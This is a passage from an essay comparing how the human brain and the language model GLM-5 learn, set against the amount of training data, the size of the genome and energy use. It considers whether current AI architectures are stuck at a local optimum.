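The human brain is one well-developed alternative to today's leading models. By common estimates, a child hears between a few million and about ten million words a year. Even at the higher rate, a person has heard only 200 million words by the age of twenty. GLM-5 trained on 28.5 trillion tokens, and because a token is a little shorter than a word, its training data contained more than 100,000 times as much language. The brain therefore shows that a physical system can learn a language, and learn to reason, from far fewer words than any leading model uses.

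Bostrom used evolution to argue that engineers can match the brain. The brain learns language from relatively few words, which supports a different conclusion, that today's engineers have missed something evolution found. There are three common objections to the comparison.

The first explanation is that people learn from more than words. By rough estimates, the two optic nerves carry a total of about 2 million bytes a second, so a four-year-old who has been awake for 16,000 hours has received about 10^14 bytes through them. GLM-5's training text, at four bytes a token, is about the same size. Yann LeCun has often made comparisons of this kind. But children who are born blind also learn to speak and reason, so the volume of visual data cannot be the whole explanation.

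The second objection is that evolution has already done much of a child's learning. This is partly true, but the human genome is too small to hold much knowledge of the world. Its 3 billion or so letters, at two bits each, take up about 750 megabytes, while GLM-5's weights would take about a thousand times as much space at one byte each. The genome does have plenty of room for a good learning procedure and a plan for the brain's wiring. If evolution supplied those, designers of artificial minds would like to find them too.

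The third objection is that brains and large models do different things. No person knows as many languages or as much law and medicine as a large model does. A brain might need far more than 200 million words of text to learn all that, but no one lives long enough to test this.

Even if all three objections fail, the comparison does not show where the advantage comes from. It might lie in the brain's wiring, in how its connections change, or in the way children choose what to attend to and get answers from adults. Only the wiring is an architecture in the sense that the transformer is. The brain's method might also run badly on any chip that multiplies large tables of numbers, and no one knows how far present designs are from a brain-like one.

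The brain therefore supports one part of Jones's claim that the transformer may be a local optimum, which is that a better design exists, at least for learning from little text. The hybrids count against the other part, that no small change improves the present design, so designers can be far from the best design without being stuck.

### Limits that designers leave behind and limits they take on

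Engineers have escaped some of the brain's limits, including its energy supply. A brain runs on about 20 watts, so by the age of twenty it has used around 3,500 kilowatt-hours. At 700 watts a chip, GLM-5's estimated 6 million chip hours took about 4.2 million kilowatt-hours, or 1,200 times as much. No animal could eat enough to supply that much energy, but for a company the electricity is one of the smaller costs. Engineers also aren't limited by the size of the skull or the slow signalling of nerve cells, and they can copy everything a model has learned into another machine.

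These escapes depend little on crossing valleys. Evolution kept brains to 20 watts because an animal has to find the food to power its brain, not because the search got stuck on a local hill. For energy and speed, the more important difference is that machines use other materials and draw on a power station. Designers get this advantage even if they search as narrowly as a lineage does. The argument about artificial minds assumed instead that the brain's important limits come from the way evolution searches.

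The limits that come from evolution's search are harder to list. A company can leave out the older brain systems that Yudkowsky had in mind, but its models inherit other things from people because they learn mainly from human writing. A designer who wanted a mind without human habits of thought would need another source of data.

A company can also pay for intermediate designs that fail, but only for as many as its budget and investors allow. A design far from current ones costs more than a nearby one because it needs new kernels and large test runs, and may have flaws that benchmarks miss. None of these limits is permanent, but they push designers towards the small steps that, according to premise 2, they can avoid.

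The need to move information limits engineers as well as evolution. Nerve fibres and their branches take up more than half of the brain's volume, and chips are idle much of the time while numbers arrive from memory. A different search method would not remove this limit, because signals have to cross a distance in any medium. Designers can only shorten the distance or send less, as they do with fixed-state layers.
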